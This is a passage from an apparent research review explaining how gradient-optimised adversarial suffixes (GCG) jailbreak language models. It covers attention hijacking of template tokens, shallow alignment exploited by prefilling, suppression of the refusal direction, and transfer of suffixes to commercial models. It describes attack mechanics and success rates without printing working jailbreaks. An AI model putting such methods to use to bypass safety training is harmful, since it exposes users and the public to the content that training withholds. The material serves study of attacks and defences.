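A correlation of this size leaves much of the variation unexplained. Ben-Tov and colleagues still call hijacking an essential property of highly universal suffixes, because the most universal ones all had exceptionally high scores. This would make strong dominance necessary for a highly universal suffix, though perhaps not sufficient.

If dominance helps to cause the jailbreak, weakening it should make attacks fail. The researchers identified the strongest 1 per cent of attention weights from the user's message to the template tokens and scaled their contributions down to a tenth. They tested this on 1,500 prompts for each model, chosen so that 60 per cent succeeded without the change.

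| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

The same change lowered the models' scores on a test of general helpfulness by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The results from the three models are causal evidence that the attacks depend on a small number of unusually strong contributions. The suffixes came from searches against the unmodified models, which made them an easier test of the change as a defence. A search against a modified model might find suffixes that spread their influence more evenly.

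### Shallow alignment

The template tokens come just before the reply, and safety training also seems to have most of its effect near that point. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this *shallow alignment*. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1 per cent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, and for the base version of Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such words, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making such an opening likely.

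Qi and colleagues tested whether safety training had worked this way by comparing the safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between their predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if training lowers the probability of the first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the later ones unchanged, the complete answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. Anything that supplies the first token undoes the whole reduction.

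Qi and colleagues also explain why ordinary training might lead to this result. People who write example replies don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model for its own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

Shallow alignment would explain why searching for an affirmative opening is an effective way to get a full answer. It would also explain why sampling many replies to a plain request sometimes yields a harmful one, since a single unusual first word may be enough. In the most direct test, Qi and colleagues used *prefilling*, in which they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The continuations were harmful 42.1 per cent of the time with five tokens and 57.0 per cent with forty.

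The researchers then trained the model further to refuse 256 harmful requests, often when the response already began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, prefilling succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on AdvBench and from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on the researchers' own set of harmful instructions, even though the new training examples contained no adversarial suffixes. This supports the view that GCG exploits shallow alignment. However, about half of the training passes used an ordinary refusal with no harmful beginning, so some of the improvement may come from the additional refusal training itself.

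Newer training methods can also affect tokens later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages made three models suppress unsafe tokens more strongly throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as after standard training. The models also resisted prefilling better. How shallow a model's alignment is therefore depends on its training, and results on Llama-2 may overstate the shallowness for models trained differently.

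### More than forced opening words

The GCG search optimises a suffix to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether suffixes have any other effect by prefilling that opening themselves. Many suffixes still raised the success rate, compared with a row of exclamation marks in the same position, so they must do more than produce the opening words. When the researchers prevented the template tokens from drawing on the suffix in these prefilled attacks, most suffixes lost more than 60 per cent of their successes.

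In some unsuccessful GCG attacks, the model agreed to help and then refused in the next sentence. The suffix had produced an affirmative opening, but this wasn't enough to prevent the refusal.

A suffix can have a lasting effect through the template tokens, because the activations at those positions stay available to the model as it generates each new word of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. A probe detected the harm far more clearly from the activations at these tokens than from those at the reply's own words, and it became more accurate as the reply went on. If the model assesses safety mainly at such tokens, a suffix that dominates them could distort the assessment. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence comes only from a probe.

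### Does the suffix hide the harm or stop the refusal?

The drop in activation along the refusal direction doesn't show whether the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Andy Zou and others. That study, *Representation Engineering*, identified a direction for harmfulness and found that adversarial suffixes barely changed the activation along it. Both results can be right if the model represents harm and refusal separately.

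According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and showed by intervention that the two have different effects. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. The work on attention suggests how this could happen with a GCG suffix. The suffix takes up most of the attention at the template tokens, so the signs of harm would remain at the positions of the request but hardly reach those tokens. The model could still write a relevant answer, because the positions in the reply can draw on the request directly. No one has yet tested this combined account on a single model.

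Researchers can look for harm and refusal in finer detail with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions *features* and hope that each one corresponds to something recognisable. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues looked for features that affect refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using seven categories of harmful request. They classed the features that affected refusal in every category as refusal features, and the rest as harm features.

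Pushing the harm features towards negative values reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Doing the same to a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5 and 19 per cent. Harm features therefore help to activate refusal features. However, the names are partly a matter of definition, because a feature could be specific to one category without representing harm.

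Their evidence about suffixes is less direct. GCG didn't work for them on either model (although Ben-Tov and colleagues found GCG suffixes that worked on chat versions of both), so they used readable suffixes with words such as "fictional" or "satirical". These suffixes reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72 per cent in Gemma and 35 per cent in Llama. In one example, the activity dropped sharply at the word "fictional", and also suppressing the harm features made little further difference. The word evidently had much the same effect on refusal as removing the signs of harm, perhaps because fiction is often an acceptable context for harmful subjects. That wouldn't explain how an unreadable string works.

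Yeo and colleagues also studied harmful requests reworded to seem innocent. When these succeeded, the refusal features were 73 per cent less active in Gemma and 40 per cent less active in Llama than for openly harmful versions of the same requests. The harm features were 49 per cent less active in Gemma but only 10 per cent less active in Llama. The same kind of attack may therefore keep one model from detecting the harm, while another still mostly detects it but complies.

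### One mechanism or many?

Attacks that begin differently could all end up reducing refusal features. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) argues that no simple mechanism is common to all jailbreaks. The researchers collected 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict, from the activations at the last prompt token, whether an attempt would succeed. For attack methods included in the training data, the probes were right at least 70 per cent of the time on all five models and over 80 per cent on three. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and the probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training.

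A probe may do poorly on a new attack method even if that method works the same way inside the model as the others. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe can predict success by learning to recognise the method, which doesn't help with methods missing from its training data. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that a universal feature may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

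Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They changed the activations in the middle layer so that a probe would predict success or failure, and the models became correspondingly more or less likely to comply. Interventions based on non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, had larger effects than those based on linear probes. This suggests that a single direction doesn't capture everything in a prompt that affects whether a jailbreak succeeds. This is consistent with the finding that one direction controls refusal, since many features of the prompt could influence that direction.

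*Between the Bars*, a paper from a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes gradient-based jailbreaks as "bugs" that induce "features". The strings are bugs because they lie far outside the text the model normally processes. A clustering method without labels for the jailbreaks could easily separate them from readable prompts with a very similar meaning. But the strings also resemble the outputs they elicit in meaning, and researchers understand the changes they cause in the model well enough to reproduce some of those changes by steering its activations directly.

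This fits the earlier findings on unreadable prompts, which are easy to tell from natural ones by their activations but lead to ordinary continuations. It also fits the research on suffixes, where the suffix dominates the template tokens to an abnormal degree but the low value on the refusal direction is normal for a harmless request. But "bugs that induce features" is more a description than a mechanism, and it leaves out the steps that connect the strange input to the familiar state.

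### Where refusal is located, and the effect of model size

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe tested whether refusal depends on activations at a single place in the network by searching for suffixes that weaken the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-chat. A suffix optimised to weaken it at every layer and position avoided stock refusal phrases on 91 per cent of new requests, compared with 84 per cent for one optimised for only the most influential layer and position. This gap could mean that refusal is spread across the network, but the researchers point out that it may instead arise because the broader objective gives the search more useful gradients.

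Refusal phrases were again a poor measure of success, since 39 per cent of the replies contained none even without a suffix. Two harmful-content classifiers judged at most 9 per cent of the replies to either suffix harmful, compared with 54 and 62 per cent when the researchers ablated the direction directly. Perhaps the suffixes weakened the direction only enough to change the wording of a refusal. The difference between 91 and 84 per cent is weak evidence about where the model decides whether to comply.

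The same researchers also ran the fast relaxation method Soft-GCG on the Gemma 3 models, with an affirmative opening as its target. Judged by whether replies contained refusal phrases, it succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time on the 1-billion-parameter model, 33.6 per cent on the 4-billion model, and never on the 12-billion model. Every attempt on the 270-million model counted as a success, but the replies had become incoherent. The researchers suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. They didn't measure this, and Arditi and colleagues found a single direction controlling refusal in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, but it can't explain the trend because all the sizes share it. Better safety training of the larger models could explain it, as could the limited computation used.

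### Which links are causal?

Interventions support several of the links between a suffix and a jailbreak, while others rest on measurements alone.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction can switch refusal on or off | Intervention | 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Arditi and colleagues |
| A GCG suffix weakens that direction and draws attention away from the request | Measurement | Qwen 1.8B, one suffix | Arditi and colleagues |
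| GCG attacks work through the template tokens | Intervention | Gemma2-2B | Ben-Tov and colleagues |
| A few strong attention contributions are needed for most GCG attacks | Intervention | Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B | Ben-Tov and colleagues |
| More universal suffixes have higher dominance scores | Correlation | Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ben-Tov and colleagues |
| Harm features help to activate refusal features | Intervention | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | Yeo and colleagues |
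| Training on refusals after harmful beginnings makes GCG less effective | Intervention on training | Llama-2-7B | Qi and colleagues |

The connection between attention and the refusal direction is still unclear. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes at the template tokens, but left open how the directions it amplifies relate to those other researchers have found. One test would be to run a successful attack on Gemma2-2B and restore the activations' component along the refusal direction at the template tokens to its value without the suffix. If the model then refused, the suffix would depend on lowering that component, and if it still complied, the suffix would have to work at least partly in another way.

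## Why do such strings exist, and why do some work on other models?

Tracing a suffix through attention and the refusal direction explains how a particular jailbreak works, but not why training produces networks whose behavior a few odd tokens can change so much, or why a string fitted to one network sometimes works on another. Most theories of adversarial inputs come from image classification, where researchers have argued about them since 2013. Several could be true at once, but they differ on when an adversarial input should transfer between models, so observing when inputs transfer is a useful way to test them.

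### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the simplest operation in a network, the weighted sum. Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker may change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The most effective change $\eta$ adds $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. With $n$ pixels and weights $w$ of average size $m$, the sum grows by

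$$w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon m n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $m$ is 0.1, the sum rises by 1 in an image of 1,000 pixels and by 100 in an image of 100,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they would typically move the sum by only about 0.3 in the larger image. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found chosen distortions much more harmful than noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are built from nearly linear components because these are easier to train. As evidence, they used an attack that computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the model's error. On handwritten digits that people could still read, the attack made a linear classifier wrong 99.9 per cent of the time and a deeper network 89.4 per cent. If the deeper network's response curved sharply, a single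 straight step should have failed more often.

On this theory, adversarial inputs fill broad regions that lie in the same direction from many images. Models that learn similar weights for the same task should therefore share many adversarial inputs and make the same mistakes on them. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. When the deep network and a much less linear type of network both misclassified one, they did so 54.3 per cent of the time.

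Later work challenged the assumption of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are markedly non-linear even very close to an image, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers don't always have adversarial examples. According to *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), adversarial examples exist when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data, regardless of the number of pixels.

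Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also emphasized high dimensions but did not rely on linearity. For one artificial dataset, they proved a bound that links a classifier's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error. The bound holds for any model, so on this dataset a classifier that makes even a few errors must be vulnerable to small changes to its inputs. How far this extends to real images is an open question.

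The linear theory is hard to apply to suffixes. An image attack combines thousands of tiny changes, whereas a 20-token suffix consists of 20 large ones. If a language model were close to linear over changes that large, a single gradient would identify the best token for every position, and GCG wouldn't need to test hundreds of swaps at each step. The theory fits soft prompts better, since a soft prompt of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has about 82,000 numbers to adjust.

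### Predictive patterns that people don't recognise

In the linear theory, an adversarial change means nothing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often contains real information about the class. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

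$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose the shape of the ears adds 1 on average to the correct class's score, a faint texture adds 0.2, and an invisible change can shift either by 0.5. After the attack, the ears still add 0.5, but the texture now subtracts 0.3. The texture is a useful but *non-robust* feature. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use both features.

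To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, every label in the resulting dataset looks wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. The researchers then trained new classifiers on this dataset and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

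| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The last row is the most surprising because if all the dogs are labelled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and should do worse than guessing. These classifiers did much better than guessing, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

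The theory predicts transfer because models trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on altered images made with a single source network. The source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

They don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that did not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn the task from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

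Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful beyond the original task. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

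Duan and colleagues' fine-tuning on unreadable instructions is the closest parallel in text, but those strings kept many readable words. Rakotonirina and colleagues found familiar transitions at the ends of optimised prompts, which is better evidence that such prompts use patterns from ordinary text.

Suffixes also sometimes contain recognisable instructions. Zou and colleagues describe one with a garbled request to restate the first sentence starting with "Sure", which is close to the search's objective. The search had started from an arbitrary string, and nothing in it rewarded readable text. Their impression was that such fragments became more common when they optimised over several requests and models. This is what we would expect if the feature theory is right, since quirks of one model don't help with the others.

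### Features stored in overlapping directions

A layer whose activations consist of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a model may need to represent many more features than that. In *superposition*, a network stores the extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the value that the network reads for feature $j$ as

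$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $v_i$ is its direction, with a length of one. The sum on the right is interference from other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can look for an input that activates many together. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the input activates each of them by 0.1, the network reads the target as having a value of 1 even though it is absent. Goodfellow's argument about pixels thus reappears as an argument about features inside the network.

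*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks, but left open how much this explains in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the experiment. Gorton and Lewis used networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how rarely each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

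They then turned to ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so they used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which they take to mean that those versions have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a strong attack activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. But they couldn't change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on its vulnerability, so they don't know how much superposition contributes.

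Stevinson and colleagues tested whether superposition can predict the attacks. For a small linear network, they derived the best possible change to the input from the directions in which the network stored the classes. A gradient search that didn't use this formula found nearly the same change, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

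One experiment tested transfer between pairs of small networks that started training from different random weights. When the inputs were statistically independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33 per cent when the inputs were correlated, and to 98 per cent when the correlations were strong enough to force nearly identical arrangements. Similar data can therefore cause transfer by making different networks store features in similar ways.

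The theory explained attacks on larger image classifiers less consistently. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the network had to represent its ten classes in two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate, at 58.7 per cent compared with 89.3 per cent. However, a strong enough standard penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79 without any artificial bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

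Language models must have some superposition, since Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers. But these experiments used only toy networks and image classifiers. A similar test on a language model would check whether a successful suffix weakly activates unusually many unrelated features.

Superposition and the feature theory can both be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain the experiment with mislabelled images. If an attack works by activating a mixture of individually useful features, a new classifier could learn something useful from the attack.

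### Inputs that safety training didn't cover

A model might also fail because nothing in its training determined what it should do with a strange input. Goodfellow and colleagues gave images of random noise to a network that classified digits. For 98 per cent of the images, the network assigned some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those cases was 93 per cent. A type of network that responds only to inputs near its learned examples never made this mistake.

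Zou and colleagues argue that most safety training prepares chat models for tricks that people write by hand, so it may not teach them to refuse a request that comes with a string of fragments. This would explain why Llama-2's tendency to avoid repeating toxic sentences disappeared when Cherepanova and Zou used optimised prompts.

Strangeness alone doesn't explain why these strings work. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests, random strings succeeded less than half as often as optimised ones. A gap in safety training also can't explain why a search can force a model to output a harmless sentence from Wikipedia, which it was never trained to withhold.

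The gap in safety training may lie more in the situations that strange strings lead to than in the strings themselves. Qi and colleagues trained models to refuse even after a response had begun harmfully, and this made GCG less effective although the training included no adversarial suffixes.

### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

Two lines of theoretical work ask what a prompt could do in principle, whatever search finds it. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component $P_{+}$ and an ill-behaved component $P_{-}$:

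$$P=\alpha P_{-}+(1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Safety training can make $\alpha$ very small. But a prompt $s$ changes the balance, because text that is more typical of one component is evidence for that component. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after the prompt are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a thousand, and every sentence of the prompt is twice as probable under the ill-behaved component. After ten sentences, the second fraction is 1,024 and the two components are about equally likely. After 17 sentences, the ill-behaved one has a probability of about 99 per cent. If $\alpha$ were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

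The result assumes that the weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero, that the attacker can write as much as needed, and that each new sentence typical of the ill-behaved component keeps favouring that component by some minimum amount on average. The third assumption is the most demanding. It requires the unwanted behaviour to form a component that stays distinguishable from the rest however long the prompt becomes, which doesn't follow from every token always having some tiny probability.

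Zou and colleagues note that their attacks are consistent with the conclusion that a model remains vulnerable if training weakens a behaviour without removing it. But the theorem would still hold if every GCG search had failed. It concerns long prompts of text typical of the ill-behaved component, and such text would usually be readable. A short string, readable or not, could also produce a large ratio between the two probabilities, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that any 20-token string does.

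### Which outputs can a short prompt reach?

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, do limit the length of the added prompt. They borrow from control theory, the study of how to steer a system through its inputs. Given a fixed piece of text, they call an output *reachable* with $k$ tokens if some added prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes that output the model's most probable continuation.

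The theorem covers a single self-attention operation. It gives an upper bound on how far the added tokens can shift the operation's output, based on the number of tokens, the size of their representations, and the most that the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector. If an output needs a larger shift, no prompt of that length can reach it. The theorem doesn't show that any particular output is reachable. It also leaves out the rest of the transformer, where later layers could amplify a small shift.

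Experiments on Falcon and Llama models with passages from Wikipedia provide evidence that short prompts are powerful. A prompt of ten tokens or fewer could make the passage's true next token the most probable continuation over 97 per cent of the time. For each of the model's 75 highest-ranked continuations, this worked at least 85 per cent of the time. The targets were single tokens, so the results don't show that a short suffix can overcome a refusal or control a whole answer.

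Counting gives another limit, which applies to any model. If the software always picks the most probable next token, each prompt leads to one reply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens but $32{,}000^{30}$ texts of 30 tokens, so these prompts can produce at most one in $32{,}000^{10}$ of the texts. However, nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and the limit doesn't rule out any particular sentence. It also doesn't restrict the random targets in *Claudini*, which were shorter than the prompts that forced them.

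### The 2023 transfer results

Neither theorem predicts whether a string found on one model will work on another. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported surprisingly high rates of transfer to commercial models. They optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models. They then tested all three on 388 harmful requests that they hadn't used in the search.

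| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With "Sure, here's" added | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
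| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures, in the last row, are for an ensemble rather than a single string. The ensemble consists of the three suffixes and their combination, and a request counts as a success if any of the four works. Four suffixes that each worked independently on 30 per cent of requests would score 76 per cent by this measure. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight replies to each input and counted a success if any of them was harmful, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

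The paper gives different figures for the GPT models elsewhere. Its introduction gives success rates of up to 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its overview of the experiments gives 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4. The figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 are the same throughout.

Transfer was still substantial. With one suffix, GPT-4 complied with about a third of the requests, compared with 8 per cent without it. The table doesn't include random suffixes, though, so some of this increase might come from adding any nonsense. The results are also specific to 2023 versions of these models, and the researchers expected their published examples to stop working because they had warned the developers.

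### Later tests of transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently, and often hardly at all. How well the strings worked depended largely on how developers had trained the models. Models trained only on examples of good responses, such as Vicuna, often refused plain harmful requests but were easy to attack with optimised strings. It was very hard to attack models trained on preferences between responses, even with strings optimised on the same model.

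These results undermine the general claim that such suffixes transfer, and they suggest that success on several open models may only reflect a weakness those models share. They don't directly contradict the earlier table, because the two studies tested different models.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what predicts whether a suffix transfers. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, they generated 10,000 GCG suffixes per model, 100 for each harmful request in a benchmark. For Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, they used one existing suffix per request. They studied transfer from one request to another on the same model, and between Qwen and Llama 3.2.

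Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on the request it was made for and succeed on others. The researchers expected suffixes to transfer more easily between requests with similar meanings, but similarity turned out to be a weak predictor. They had more success with three measurements based on the refusal direction $v$. If $a$ is the list of activations for a request alone and $a'$ the list with the suffix added, the measurements are:

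- $a\cdot v$, which is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction;
- $a\cdot v-a'\cdot v$, the *suffix push*, which is how much the suffix weakens this;
- the *orthogonal shift*, which is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

In a statistical model combining the three measurements, a larger push and a larger orthogonal shift were each associated with more success on all four language models. Requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, clearly so on three of the four. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in the push roughly tripled the odds of success, with the other measurements at their averages. For suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few attacks succeeded that no effect was statistically significant.

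The predictions were far from complete, with scores ranging from 0.07 for Vicuna to 0.28 for Qwen on a scale where 0 means the measurements add nothing and 1 is a perfect fit. Explaining a suffix's success by its large push also comes close to restating that the suffix has weakened refusal, and does not explain why a string made for one model or request would also weaken it for another.

To test for causation, Ball and colleagues added a reward for the push to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2. The best of six settings raised success from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix. A reward for the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent of 2,000 combinations. In both cases, too strong a reward made the suffixes worse. They also reworded requests to activate the refusal direction more or less strongly. Success changed as expected, but the correlations were only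 −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. These results support a small causal role for the measured quantities, but the experiments covered transfer between requests within a single model, not transfer between models.

### Shared data, shared features or weak safety training?

Zou and colleagues suggest that training data explains the high success rates on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image models has shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copies. This could also explain why the same suffixes hardly ever worked on Claude 2.

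Zou and colleagues' table gives this idea only mixed support. The better of the Vicuna suffixes did no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. It did nearly as well on PaLM-2, which comes from another company, though the PaLM-2 successes were counted more generously. The low rates for Claude may also be partly due to a filter that seemed to block some inputs before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues propose training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models become more successful. They report that a suffix optimised on models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred best on average, but an average over several commercial models can't show whether Claude itself became more vulnerable.

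Shared features could explain transfer without any copying. Some suffixes worked on models that divide text into tokens differently, so their effect can't have depended entirely on how one model represents particular tokens. Recognisable fragments, such as the garbled instruction about "Sure", would probably affect many models trained to follow instructions. But if shared features were the whole explanation, transfer should be about equally common in both directions, since both models have those features, and suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen worked much more often than those moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

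Weak safety training easily explains this asymmetry, because Qwen was already the easier model to jailbreak. It also fits Meade and colleagues' comparison of training methods, and Xiao and colleagues' finding that suffixes made for Llama-2 worked far more often on Mistral-7B than on Gemma-7B. It is the best-supported explanation of why some models are much easier to attack than others. But it doesn't explain why an optimised string would work better than a random one on a model that wasn't used in the search. The models probably need to share some features for that to happen. Similar training data is a plausible reason why they would, although the direct evidence for this link comes from toy networks.

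When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models, its success on commercial models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models was still slowly decreasing. They see this as a sign of overfitting. Perhaps the early swaps relied on features that many models share, and the later ones on quirks of the four open models. If so, a lower loss on those four models is a poor guide to whether the suffix will work on others.

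## Do explanations built on ordinary inputs hold for these?

If some of a suffix's effect comes from the quirks of one model, an existing explanation of that model may not cover it. Researchers usually build and test their explanations on ordinary inputs. An explanation can pass every such test and still leave out the effect of a string that no one would write, or explain it wrongly.

An explanation that fails on an optimised prompt may still hold for ordinary inputs. Similarly, a spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load is large enough to deform the metal, so an engineer who measured only small loads would have found a law that is true within a limited range. If the law also failed for some small loads, it would be false, or at least incomplete, even within that range. So when an explanation fails on an optimised prompt, one has to check how well it held for ordinary inputs,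 because it can be accurate on average and still fail on some of them.

Some explanations built on ordinary inputs also hold for adversarial ones. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary requests, and activations along it still showed the effect of an adversarial suffix.

### Which words mattered

The simplest explanations say which parts of the input an output depended on. Let $f(y\mid x)$ be the probability a model gives to its answer $y$ for the question $x$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the question without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is then

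$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

If removing a word lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.8 to 0.3, the word's importance is 0.5. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, estimated this score from the gradient, much as HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap. They then removed the least important word, recomputed the scores, and repeated these steps as long as the model gave the same answer. This procedure, called *input reduction*, should leave the words that the answer depends on.

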